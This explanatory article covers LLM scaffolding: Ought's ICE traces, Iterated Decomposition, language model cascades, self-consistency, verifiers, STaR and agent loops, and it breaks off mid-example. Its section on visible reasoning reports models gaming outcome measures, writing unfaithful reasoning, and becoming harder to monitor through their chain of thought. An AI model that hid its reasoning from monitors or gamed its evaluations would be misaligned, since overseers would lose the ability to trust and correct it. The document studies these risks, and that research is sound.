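The same story had a contradiction that debugging tools could not fix. It begins with Morris, a character who hates eating flies, and ends with a hint that Morris finds them delicious. Each paragraph came from a separate model call that did not receive the others as input. One user in the earlier pilot work had a similar problem and added an extra input to keep track of previous outputs by hand.

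A study of four people can show that such problems occur, but not how common they are. Four successes out of four are also weak evidence, because a group of four would all succeed about one time in twenty even if only 47% of similar people could build a working chain. The study had no comparison tool, so it can't show that breakpoints or unit tests were the reason participants succeeded. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have picked tasks that were easy to split, and they did not measure how often the finished chains gave good results.

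### Why Ought wanted the steps in view

Ought built similar tools out of concern for AI safety. It had been interested in breaking up tasks since before GPT-3, and its *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. With a computer and 15 minutes, you can answer some questions. You could answer much harder ones if, during those minutes, you could hand up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have 15 minutes each but work so fast that their answers arrive at once. If each copy also had 100 assistants, you would have 10,100 helpers, none of whom would need to understand the whole problem.

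Ought wanted to know which problems such an arrangement could and could not solve. The idea is central to Iterated Distillation and Amplification, a proposal by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. People would record how they break their thinking into small tasks, a model would learn to imitate them, and repeated use of the model would then replace those assistants.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) connects checking steps to how AI systems should be supervised. Under outcome supervision, developers adjust a system based on how good its final results are. Under process supervision, they judge whether each step is sensible. The James Webb Space Telescope is an example of relying on process. Engineers expected it to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, without having watched many similar telescopes unfold.

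In a process-based system, each part has a job that makes sense without reference to the final score. A system can have several parts without being process-based. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at expert level, has three networks, one of which looks like a model of the game world. DeepMind trained all three together to win games, so that network doesn't have to represent anything a person could recognise.

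Ought expected two benefits from supervising the process. It may be the only option for tasks such as forecasts over several decades, where nobody can wait for the outcomes. A system also has less incentive to game outcome measures if developers do not train it on them.

### A trace of a cookie problem

ICE, Ought's Python library, lets builders see the steps of programs that split up a task, which Ought calls recipes. In Ought's *Hello World*, the recipe ends with a call to `recipe.main`, which automatically traces the file's asynchronous functions. These can wait for something slow, such as a model's reply, while other work continues. ICE saves the trace and prints a link to a page where the builder can click on any traced function to see its inputs, output and source code. It does not trace ordinary functions, on the assumption that they are quick and simple.

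The Factored Cognition Primer is Ought's tutorial for ICE. One of its chapters, Ought's *Checking reasoning steps*, has a model check the solution to a word problem. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies, 16 people share them equally, and the question is how many each person gets. The recipe starts with a correct four-step solution and makes a separate call about each step. Slightly shortened, the prompt for the third one is:

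```
Consider this question: [the cookie problem]
Here are the first few steps of an answer: [steps 1 to 3]
Is step 3 correct, assuming that the previous steps are correct?
Answer Yes or No.
```

The program doesn't wait for a written verdict. It reads how probable the model considers "Yes" as the next token, and gets these results:

| Step | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|
| 4 × 2 = 8 dozen cookies | 0.76 |
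| 12 × 8 = 96 cookies | 0.57 |
| 96 / 16 = 6 cookies each | 0.51 |
| The final answer is 6 | 0.83 |

The trace shows the run as a tree, with the four checks under the function that started them. A builder who wonders about the 0.51 can open that check and read the exact prompt the model received. LangSmith, a later service from the company behind LangChain, records runs similarly.

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.18 for the whole solution, even though every step is correct. The probabilities can be multiplied without assuming that the steps are independent, because each prompt asks about a step on the condition that the earlier ones are right. The weak point is the model's judgement. One example can't establish that it is badly calibrated, but a checker that gives 96 divided by 16 a probability barely above one half will flag many good steps or let many bad ones through. The Primer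 leaves it as an exercise for readers to work out how anyone can be confident that the answer is right if neither checking the answer nor checking the steps produces a high probability.

### Iterated Decomposition

A trace is more immediately useful for finding the step that needs work. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe a routine for this. A programmer starts with the simplest way of dividing a task that might work, runs it on examples with known answers and scores the results. For each wrong answer, the programmer uses the trace to find the step that failed, then improves that step by splitting it further, giving it more context or changing its prompt. The programmer repeats this until the results are good enough or time and money run out.

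Reppert and colleagues at Ought tried this on three tasks connected with Elicit, Ought's research assistant for reading scientific papers. The first two concerned randomised trials in medicine and similar fields. One was to determine whether a trial had used a placebo and describe it. The other was to identify the experiments a paper reported, the groups of participants (called arms) in each, and how well participants stuck to their treatment. The third task used QASPER, a set of questions about papers on language processing. The baseline for each comparison was Elicit's existing method, in which a small ranking model picked the most relevant paragraph and text-davinci-002 answered from that paragraph alone.

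| Task | Test items | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| Describe the placebo | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Identify the experiments | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Identify the arms | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Describe adherence to treatment | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

The placebo task is the best example of this routine. The existing method had misclassified 14 trials, all of which had a placebo. In every case, the ranking step had missed the clearest mention of the placebo. The new version processed each paragraph separately and combined the answers. It also generated a description of every trial arm and checked whether any resembled a placebo group, as a human reader might. The traces showed that this second part had contributed almost nothing, which the final score alone would not have revealed.

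A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" classified 94% of the trials correctly without a language model. It described the placebo correctly only 10% of the time, so decomposition was more useful for that task. But the test had only 20 items, so the rise from 25% to 65% was from five correct descriptions to 13.

The papers contained the relevant information on adherence for only 56 of the 135 arms, so a program that always answered "not mentioned" would have scored 59%, better than the existing method. The 70% score is a modest improvement on that. Reppert and colleagues also point out that several answers often came from the same paper and so were not independent, which makes their statistical test look more favourable than it should.

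Some of the gains had little to do with splitting the task. For adherence, a better way of choosing paragraphs raised accuracy from 53% to 61%. It kept a paragraph if the model, after reading it, gave a low probability to the continuation "The answer to the question is not mentioned in the excerpt". Adding solved examples to the prompt then raised accuracy to 70%. Adding another call to remove unneeded paragraphs, or to insert missing context into them, lowered accuracy to 54%. Paragraph selection combined with solved examples also did best on QASPER, so its success was probably not limited to medical trials.

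### Do visible steps make a system safer?

Ought wanted safety as well as better answers, and its argument for safety requires that important tasks can be divided into steps that make sense by themselves. Literature review looks like a good candidate because researchers already follow procedures for it. But the contradictory story about Morris is a small example of work whose parts depend on one another, and MathQA is an example of work whose difficulty may lie in one unwritten reasoning step. ICE can also display runs with thousands of model calls, far more than anyone will read. Reppert and colleagues expect models to do most of the splitting and checking eventually, in which case people would understand the process only in principle.

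The visible text must also be what produces the result. A model can write a plausible explanation but reach its answer for other reasons. Reppert and colleagues acknowledge this about chain-of-thought reasoning, where nobody can confirm that the written steps were necessary. Separate calls partly address the problem. If the last call receives the reasoning but not enough other information to solve the problem, the reasoning must have contributed to the answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) supports this with experiments in which answering each subquestion in a fresh context produced reasoning that reflected how the model reached its answer more faithfully than ordinary chains of thought did.

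But that remedy can reduce accuracy. Bu and colleagues found that chains became much less accurate when later steps did not receive the original problem. A builder may therefore have to choose between showing that the reasoning passes through each step and giving each step all the information it needs. Even when a call is well isolated, a trace can show which paragraph the model chose but not why.

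A person or a program then has to catch the bad steps. If the checker is a model, it may share the weaknesses of the model it checks. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without revealing which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each error was, models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models. A different model may be a better checker, but errors become harder to catch as the answering models improve. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), which paired 15 answering models with 15 checking models, weak models often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to reject. Stronger models made fewer such surface errors.

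Ought calls process supervision "safety by construction", arguing that a system gains nothing from faking good outcomes if nobody optimises it for outcomes. That is reasonable, but a model trained on people's approval of its steps could still learn to write steps that look better than they are. The parts of the system also involve some outcome training. According to Ought, this is true of all neural networks, because training adjusts every layer to make the whole network perform well.

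*Iterated Decomposition* used known answers to find which version of a program worked best. This is very different from training a network on the score, because people made and understood each change. But the three case studies therefore did not test the situation Ought cares about most, in which no correct answers are available and only the process can be judged.

Finally, people have to be willing to use such systems, and this is where Ought most doubted its own approach. It wrote that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any single measure. A developer can start with a sensible division of labour, then adjust all the parts to raise one overall score. As the score improves, the parts gradually stop meaning anything on their own. Computer vision and language processing had both gone from structured systems to end-to-end ones. Reppert and colleagues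 expected outcome-based training to "eventually crush process supervision performance-wise" unless better tools for process supervision appeared.

Ought hoped that an advanced process-based system could protect itself by having one part propose changes and another reject any that made the system harder to understand. The owners would have to want such a rule and keep it while competitors' scores went up, and Ought admits that this defence works only for individual systems. Economics might do more to keep systems modular, since a general part that many products can share is cheaper than a new network for each, though the shared part can still be very large and opaque.

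### Visible reasoning in 2025 and 2026

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in words before answering, have made readable steps important again. The steps are now mostly in one model's chain of thought instead of a written program. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and safety organisations, says that reading the chain of thought offers a chance to catch the intention to misbehave, but warns that this chance may not last. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can work far better than watching only its actions and outputs.

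The warning is proving justified. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better pretraining makes a model better at reasoning without writing anything down, and that reinforcement learning can increase its control over what it does write. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, already reports a decline in monitorability from earlier models. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a similar decline in the institute's own pre-release tests.

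These results concern text that a model writes for itself, and they do not carry over directly to scaffolding. A program can always log what it passes from one call to the next, however good the model becomes at reasoning without writing out its steps. But the log contains less as the model does more within each call. If a model can do five steps of unwritten reasoning in a single call, the log shows only a question and an answer.

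## Language model cascades as probability models

A trace records one run of a scaffold. At any temperature above zero, a second run on the same question may take different steps and end in a different answer. In *Language Model Cascades*, Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), most of them at Google Research, proposed a way to describe all the possible runs and the probability of each. The short position paper, presented at a machine-learning workshop in July 2022, mainly argues that several techniques from the previous year are programs of the same kind.

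### Random variables made of text

A random variable has a value that depends on chance, such as the number a die will show. In a cascade, the value is a string, meaning a piece of text of any length. A language model gives every string a probability, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Each call samples a string, meaning it draws one at random according to those probabilities.

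p(A | Q) means the probability of an answer A given a question Q. For a language model, anything to the right of the bar is text in the prompt.

A second operation, conditioning, fixes one variable at an observed value and updates the probabilities of the others. If two dice add up to ten, the first must be a four, five or six, each equally likely. The total is observed after the first throw, but it still changes what we should believe about that throw.

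A probabilistic programming language is an ordinary programming language with these two operations added. Dohan and colleagues define a cascade as a program in such a language in which some of the random variables are strings sampled from a language model. In simplified form, a small one looks like this:

```
thought = sample(model, question)
answer  = sample(model, question, thought)
observe(answer, "9")
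```

The first two lines are a familiar chain of two calls. The third keeps only the runs that end in "9". A cascade can also contain loops and branches, so the number of variables may differ between runs.

### Three thoughts and two answers

"Thought" is Dohan and colleagues' word for the reasoning a model writes before its answer. The probability of getting a particular thought followed by a particular answer is:

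```
p(A, T | Q) = p(A | T, Q) × p(T | Q)
```

The model first writes the thought, then writes the answer conditioned on that thought. The formula is the same for a chain of thought in one completion and a chain of two calls, as long as the second call receives the first call's full prompt and output.

Many different thoughts can lead to the same answer. To find the total probability of an answer, we add up all the ways of reaching it:

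```
p(A | Q) = sum over all T of p(A | T, Q) × p(T | Q)
```

Suppose a model has only three possible thoughts about a problem, and the answer is always 7 or 9.

| Thought | Its probability | Then 7 | Then 9 | Thought and 7 | Thought and 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Third | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 0.48 | 0.52 |

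The answer 9 is more probable overall than 7, by 0.52 to 0.48, because two different lines of reasoning lead to it. The first thought is the most likely one, and it almost certainly leads to 7.

A real model can produce far too many possible thoughts to sum over them all. Wei and colleagues' chain-of-thought prompting usually took the most probable token at each step, which produces one likely thought and ignores the rest.

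### Self-consistency

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, estimated the sum by voting. Their method samples many chains of thought for the same question and returns the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. Each sample is one run of the two-step program, so an answer appears roughly in proportion to its total probability across all chains of thought. The proportion is not exact because they sampled at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, which make likely tokens more likely than they are under the model's own probabilities.

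With 40 samples per question, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, went from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K. Code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, went from 60.1% to 78.0%. The much smaller UL2 rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

The vote is reliable only when one answer is clearly more likely than the others. In the example above, a vote over 40 samples would pick 9 only about 60% of the time, and a vote over a thousand about 90%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches the method and puts the point of diminishing returns at about 40 samples. It also notes that the vote can return the right answer even when the model is wrong most of the time, provided that the wrong answers are scattered and the right ones agree.

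A vote finds the answer that the model is most likely to give. If that answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to return it. Wang and colleagues expected correct lines of reasoning to agree on an answer more often than faulty ones, and their scores suggest that they usually did on these benchmarks.

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole text, which cut PaLM's score to 59.9%. A probable text already appears more often among the samples, so this weight counts its probability twice, and it also favours short texts. After they adjusted the weights for length, the score was 74.1%, almost the same as for a plain vote, because the adjusted probabilities were similar for nearly all the solutions. They took this as a sign that the model could not distinguish its good solutions from its bad ones.

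Voting also requires short answers that a program can compare. Two sound essays on the same question will never match word for word.

Voting is not chaining, because nothing passes from one sample to the next. In Dohan and colleagues' terms, though, it is a way to get an answer from the two-step cascade.

### Verifiers

A verifier is a second model that estimates whether a solution is right, so that better solutions can count for more than they would in a vote that weights every line of reasoning equally. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and built a verifier for it. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on the training problems, sampled 100 solutions to each problem and labelled every solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second copy of GPT-3 to predict those labels. For each new problem, the system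 generated 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated highest. The improvement was about as large as they would have expected from a model 30 times the size.

In a cascade, the verdict is another random variable, V, which is 1 if the reasoning is valid and the answer correct. The program observes that V is 1 and works out which answers are probable in that case. For reasoning with N steps and a verdict on each, Dohan and colleagues write:

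```
p(A | Q, all V = 1)  ∝  sum over all T1…TN of
    p(A | T1…TN, Q) × product over t = 1…N of
        [ p(Tt | T1…Tt−1, Q) × p(Vt = 1 | T1…Tt, Q) ]
```

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each answer's result by the total for all answers turns the results into probabilities. Inside the brackets, the first factor is the chance that the model writes step t after the earlier steps, and the second is the chance that the verifier approves that step.

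If each thought in the example is a single step, and a verifier approves the first with probability 0.9 and the other two with probability 0.3, the result is 0.36 for 7 and 0.18 for 9. The answer 7, which narrowly lost the vote, is now twice as likely as 9.

Ought's check of the cookie problem computed the approval factors in this formula and multiplied them to get 0.18 for a correct solution. Although that is worryingly low for judging one solution on its own, in a cascade it only has to be higher than the scores of other solutions. But solutions with more steps are at a disadvantage, because each extra step multiplies the score by another number below one.

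Cobbe and colleagues' system differs from the formula in two ways. It returned the single best-rated solution instead of summing over the solutions that led to each answer, although they also tried a vote among the top-rated solutions. Its labels depended only on the final answer, so a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning was labeled correct. Ought calls this outcome supervision. *V-STaR* (2024) calls this kind of verifier an "outcome-supervised reward model" and this selection method "best-of-k".

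A verifier's mistakes also limit how much extra sampling can help. Cobbe and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose as they generated more solutions per problem, up to 400, and then began to fall. They suspected that larger samples were more likely to include wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

### STaR and the missing reasoning

Conditioning also works backwards, from a known answer to the reasoning that could have led to it. Suppose we learn that the correct answer in the example is 9. The probability of the first thought then falls from 0.4 to 0.04 / 0.52, or about 0.08, while the probability of each of the others rises to about 0.46.

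This is useful for training because many datasets contain questions and answers but no reasoning. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a model generate the missing reasoning. The model writes reasoning and an answer for every training question, and the program keeps the attempts that end in the right answer. For each question the model got wrong, the program gives it the right answer as a hint and has it try again to write reasoning that leads there. The program then removes the hints, fine-tunes the original model on everything it has kept, and repeats the process with the improved model.

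Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, it scored 72.5%, 12.5 points more than the same model fine-tuned on answers alone. A fine-tuned model about 30 times larger scored 73.0%. Each question had five options, though, so poor reasoning could often pass the filter by luck.

Dohan and colleagues interpret STaR as a version of expectation–maximisation, a standard statistical method for learning from incomplete data. This method alternates between filling in the missing values with the current model and adjusting the model to fit them. The notation covers fine-tuning methods such as STaR as well as scaffolding.

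Viewing STaR this way also helped researchers find a fault in it. In *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, Phan, Hoffman, Dohan and colleagues (2023) point out that STaR gives too little weight to hard questions, because a question with no successful attempt drops out of the training data. Their method, TRICE, stores one line of reasoning for each question and replaces it only when a new sample reaches the right answer. A hard question therefore stays in training once the model has solved it, even if the next attempts fail. TRICE also learns from incorrect attempts by making them less likely. On GSM8K and a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it typically improved accuracy more than STaR did.

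### Selection-inference and tools

The notation makes clear what a step does not receive. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022), from DeepMind, alternates between two kinds of call. The selection call reads the question and a list of facts, and picks the relevant facts. For "What is Emily afraid of?", it might pick "Emily is a wolf" and "Wolves are afraid of mice". The inference call receives only those two facts, not the question or the other facts, and concludes that Emily is afraid of mice. The program adds this conclusion to the list and starts the next round.

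```
selection:  p(S | facts, Q)
inference:  p(I | S)
```

Creswell and colleagues left the question out of the second line so that the inference call could not skip the reasoning and guess at an answer. The selection call often made up facts when it was free to write its own text, so they had the model score each fact on the list and took the most probable one.

On ten logic tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model used in this way was almost three times as accurate as when it answered directly, and it often beat a 280-billion-parameter model. But Creswell and colleagues chose tasks that supplied all the necessary facts, so the results show little about problems where a system has to find the facts first.

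Creswell and colleagues fixed the number of rounds in advance. Dohan and colleagues' version adds a random variable called "stop". The model generates a value for it after each round, and the loop ends when that value is "yes". The builder still chooses what happens in each round, but the model's output determines the number of rounds.

A call to a tool is an ordinary line in such a program. For example, Cobbe and colleagues trained their models to write calculations in a set format, and a calculator supplied the result in place of sampled tokens. The line could also call a web browser, as in OpenAI's WebGPT. Dohan and colleagues also expected the approach to extend to images, and mentioned Socratic Models, which links language models with models for other media.

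### Twenty Questions

The only experiment in Dohan and colleagues' paper is a version of the game Twenty Questions. LaMDA, with 137 billion parameters, played both Alice, who knew a secret concept, and Bob, who had to find it by asking yes-or-no questions. Bob had ten questions instead of the usual twenty. The program began each question with "Is the concept" and let the model finish it. If Alice's reply contained the secret word, the program replaced that word with "concept".

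Dohan and colleagues ran 50 conversations for each of 40 concepts at a temperature of 1.0. They report that LaMDA solved 29% of the tasks, but their appendix lists 11 successes, which would be 27.5%. The successes include "apple", "shoes" and "cow", but also "love" and "beauty". The failures include "television" and "defenestrate".

"Language Model Cascades" doesn't state how many of the 50 conversations had to succeed for a concept to count as solved. If one was enough, a concept that Bob found in only 2% of games would have had a 64% chance of counting. The test for success was also lenient, since the secret word only had to appear in one of Bob's questions. In a sample game about "love", Bob won by asking whether the concept was abstract, "such as love or happiness". The experiment included no other method for comparison, so it mainly shows that the program runs.

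Dohan and colleagues describe conditioning on Alice saying yes as early as possible, then working out which questions Bob should ask. This would have been the more interesting use of the theory, but they did not try it. Their program used rejection sampling, which meant playing each game forwards and discarding the failures. They acknowledge that they evaluated no other inference method.

This is a serious limitation, because rejection sampling soon requires too much computation. In the example with three thoughts, about half the runs end in 9, so conditioning on that answer discards only the other half. If the right answer had a probability of one in a thousand, the program would need a thousand runs on average to get one it could keep. If a verifier approved each of ten steps half the time, about one run in 1,024 would pass.

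Dohan and colleagues call efficient inference the core technical challenge. One remedy they suggest is training a language model to fill in the unknown strings directly. *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023) describes such a method, in which a model learns to sample the reasoning that connects a given question to a given answer.

### The other kind of cascade

Engineers also use "cascade" for a system that tries a cheap model first and calls an expensive one only when necessary. Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, use it this way in a paper with the same main title. The small model answers every question, and a deferral rule determines which questions also go to the large model. The average cost per question is:

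```
small model's cost + share deferred × large model's cost
```

If the large model costs 20 times as much as the small one and receives 30% of the questions, the average cost per question is 7 times the small model's.

It is hard to tell when the small model's answer is good enough. The obvious test is the probability the model assigns to its answer, but long answers have low probabilities whatever their quality, so this rule defers too many of them to the larger model. Averaging over the tokens tends to defer too many short answers instead. Gupta and colleagues got better results by training a rule on the probabilities of individual tokens.

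Dohan and colleagues define cascades broadly enough to include a system that tries a cheap model first and passes hard questions to a larger one, since a cascade can contain any branch. But their definition is not intended for saving money, and none of their examples passes hard questions to a larger model. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless list the Dohan paper among work on cascades of this kind.

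### What LangChain took from the idea

Harrison Chase, who created LangChain three months after the workshop, named Dohan among several people when asked whom he most admired in AI. In the 2024 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *LangChain’s Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, he mentioned the "early model cascades papers" and conversations from LangChain's first days, and called Dohan "incredibly just influential in the way that I think about things".

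The remark is good evidence of a personal influence, but it does not connect Dohan to any particular feature. In the same interview, Chase describes standard connections to models and other software, ready-made patterns, and a way of linking steps into chains. These correspond to the half of the cascades paper about composition, and none of them involves observing a value and working out what it implies about the other steps.

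LangChain's users may not have missed having inference algorithms. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* that the chain-of-thought examples in Dohan and colleagues' paper mostly didn't need one, because running the program forwards was enough. The same is true of a typical product, which needs one answer to one question. The criticism applies less to verifiers and STaR, which condition on something, but Dohan and colleagues ran no experiments with those.

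Dohan and colleagues added a common description of methods that other researchers had presented separately. Some of the paper's ideas were older. Zelikman and colleagues had written the same sum over thoughts in March 2022, and Lew and colleagues trace the use of language models inside probabilistic programs to 2020 work by Lew and others.

### Probabilistic programs after 2022

Lew and colleagues addressed the inference problem with a Python library called LLaMPPL. In one of their examples, the model must continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. The simplest approach blocks every token that would immediately break the rule, but this leads to dead ends such as "30-yr fixed mortg", where the model has started "mortgage" and can't finish it.

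LLaMPPL uses sequential Monte Carlo. The program extends several unfinished texts a little at a time. After each step, it scores them by how well they satisfy the constraints and how probable they are under the model, then drops the weak ones and copies the strong ones. It can therefore abandon a bad start after a few words, whereas rejection sampling has to complete a text before discarding it.

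The method needs the probabilities of possible next tokens at every step. Working one token at a time would have required far too many calls through OpenAI's interface, so Lew and colleagues ran Meta's LLaMA models on their own computers. Most scaffolding in 2022 relied on interfaces like OpenAI's, which may be another reason this kind of inference did not spread with it.

People still had to write a program for each task. Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) automated this step in *Self-Steering Language Models* with DisCIPL, a system in which GPT-4o reads the task and writes a LLaMPPL program. Llama-3.2-1B, a far smaller model, then generates the text under the program's control. They tested DisCIPL on sentences and paragraphs with strict rules, such as an exact number of characters, and on puzzles such as planning a trip. The table gives the share of outputs that obeyed all the rules,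 with a coherence score out of 10 in brackets.

| Method | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 4% (9.0) | 60% (7.8) | 8% (8.7) |
| DisCIPL, rejection sampling | 11% (8.6) | 79% (8.2) | 25% (9.0) |
| DisCIPL, sequential Monte Carlo | 81% (5.7) | 88% (7.5) | 42% (6.4) |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% (9.1) | 87% (9.3) | 25% (9.4) |
| o1 alone | 95% (7.7) | 99% (8.8) | 82% (9.0) |

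The second and third rows provide the comparison that was missing in 2022. Better inference helped enormously on sentences, where an unguided attempt almost never satisfied the rules, and modestly on paragraphs, where most attempts already did. It also made the text less coherent, according to the model that Grand and colleagues used as a judge. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 satisfied the rules more often on all three sets without any program. GPT-4o also had help from programs in its prompt that the researchers had written by hand for other tasks.

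*Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (Garg, Israel and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to code that a model has already written. Suppose a model has to add the smallest positive even number to the smallest prime, and writes `return 0 + 2`, where the 0 should be a 2. The model also gave a probability to every other digit it could have written in place of the 0, but these probabilities normally go unused. The paper treats the digits and operators in the code as random variables and uses their probabilities to sample new versions of the program, without calling the model again.

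With five extra versions of each program, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Coder rose from 82.7% to 84.8% on GSM8K, and the 0.5-billion-parameter model rose from 24.9% to 28.5%. The higher scores allow six candidates per problem instead of one and rely on a verifier to find a good one, although producing the extra five takes almost no additional compute.

To justify the method mathematically, Garg and colleagues assume that the rest of the code does not depend on the token they replace. This assumption is often false, since a model that had written a different digit might also have written a different next line. The sampled programs therefore only approximate what the model would have written if called again.

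## Agents that choose their next action

In Dohan and colleagues' version of selection-inference, the model decided when to stop, but every round consisted of the same two calls. In an agent, the model's output determines both which step comes next and when to stop, whereas in a chain the builder's code fixes the order in advance.

Chains and agents differ in the program around the model. Both can use the same version of GPT-3, which only continues text in either case. An agent's program treats some of that text as a command, carries it out and adds the result to the next prompt.

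### A chain with a fork in it

It is unclear whether this definition covers a chain with a classification step. In the typing aid from *AI Chains*, the model classifies text by whether it contains an abbreviation, and the result determines which of two branches runs next.

The typing aid is still a chain, because the model makes only that one choice and the run ends after one branch, whatever the model writes. The program has only two possible routes, so the builder can draw and test both in advance.

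A small agent might be able to search an encyclopedia, look up a word on the current page, or finish with an answer. In at most seven steps, it can reach an answer through 127 different sequences of those actions (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 64). The model also writes the search terms, so the number of possible routes is far larger, and no builder can test them all. The builder also has to limit the number of steps, since the model may never choose to finish.

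The difference between the two designs is one of degree. A builder could turn the typing aid's classifier into a very simple agent by running it again after each branch and adding "done" to its categories. Selection-inference with a "stop" variable falls between the two designs.

### The agent loop

The program that runs an agent can be very short:

```
text = instructions + solved examples + task
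repeat at most 7 times:
    output = call_model(text, stop before "Observation")
    action, argument = parse(output)
    if action is "finish":
        return argument
    result = run_tool(action, argument)
    text = text + output + "Observation: " + result
return "no answer found"
```

Instructions or examples in the prompt show which actions are available and how to write them. The program looks for an action in each completion, such as `Search[High Plains]`, runs the search, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Models in 2022 kept no memory between calls, so this growing text was the agent's only record of what it had done.

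The stop setting in the third line ends the completion at the word that introduces a result. Without it, a completion model that has just written `Search[High Plains]` will go on to write a plausible search result. In the next call, this invented result would look exactly like a real one.

Parsing has the same weakness as the handovers in PromptChainer. If the model writes "I will look for the High Plains" instead of using the required format, the program has nothing to run. It can stop, or add an error message to the text and let the model try again.

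The loop also uses up the context window. If the prompt starts at 1,500 tokens and each round adds 150, seven calls would send 13,650 tokens in total, because each call includes all the earlier text. The original GPT-3 would have exceeded its 2,048-token window by the fifth call. Later models had windows about twice as large, but a task with many possible actions also needed more examples in the prompt.

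### Self-Ask and the missing second step

Two papers from October 2022 turned this loop into methods that others could copy, and LangChain soon packaged both. In *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how often a model got a question combining two facts wrong even though it could answer both parts separately. GPT-3 failed in about 40% of these cases. Larger versions answered more of the separate parts correctly but were no better at combining them.

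Press and colleagues' remedy, Self-Ask, uses solved examples that teach the model to write and answer smaller questions first. To find out who was president of the United States when superconductivity was discovered, the text runs like this:

```
Are follow up questions needed here: Yes.
Follow up: When was superconductivity discovered?
Intermediate answer: Superconductivity was discovered in 1911.
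Follow up: Who was president of the U.S. in 1911?
Intermediate answer: William Howard Taft.
So the final answer is: William Howard Taft.
```

If the model writes all of this in one completion, it is a chain of thought with a fixed layout. The layout makes it easy to add a search engine. The program stops the model after each follow-up question, sends the question to Google and puts Google's answer on the next line. Self-Ask with search is an agent with a single tool, because the model decides what to ask, how many times to ask and when to answer.

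Press and colleagues tested both versions with text-davinci-002 on three sets of questions that require several facts. They wrote one of the sets, Bamboogle, which has 125 questions that Google's highlighted answers got wrong.

| Method | Bamboogle | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 17.6% | 25.4% | 5.6% |
| Chain of thought | 46.4% | 29.8% | 12.6% |
| Self-Ask | 57.6% | 30.0% | 13.8% |
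| Self-Ask with search | 60.0% | 40.1% | 15.2% |

The benefit of search depended heavily on the questions. It added ten points on 2WikiMultiHopQA but only 2.4 on Bamboogle, or three more correct answers out of 125. Most of the improvement on Bamboogle came from writing out the smaller questions.

### ReAct

Self-Ask suits questions that can be split into sub-questions. ReAct, short for reasoning and acting, is more general because the model can choose among different actions and write any kind of reasoning between them.

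Shunyu Yao, its first author, got the idea from text adventure games, in which a player reads a description of a place and types a command. Researchers usually trained agents for these games by reinforcement learning, over millions of steps of trial and error. In *Language Agents*, a 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast, Yao contrasts this with a human player, who reasons that they need the sword to kill the monster and that the sword is in the room behind the wooden door. By about November 2021, Yao had a prototype that wrote out such thoughts, but the games were too hard for it. It worked when Yao moved it to simpler games and to Wikipedia during an internship at Google.

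Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, describe the method as an addition to the set of things an agent can do:

```
Â = A ∪ L
```

A is the set of ordinary actions, such as searching or clicking, and L is the set of all possible pieces of text. When the model chooses from L, it writes a thought, so "thinking can be an extra tool", as Yao said on the podcast. A thought has no effect on the outside world and returns no result. It only becomes part of the text that the model reads before its next choice.

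For factual questions, the agent had three actions. `Search` returned the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, or a list of similar titles if the page did not exist. `Lookup` returned the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, like the find command in a browser. `Finish` gave the answer. Yao and colleagues made these tools weaker than the best search systems of the time so that the model would have to reason about what to look for.

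One of the solved examples in the prompt asks how high the land is in the area that the eastern part of the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building, extends into. Shortened, and with some thoughts left out, it goes:

```
Thought 1:      I need to find where the eastern sector extends, then how high that area is.
Action 1:       Search[Colorado orogeny]
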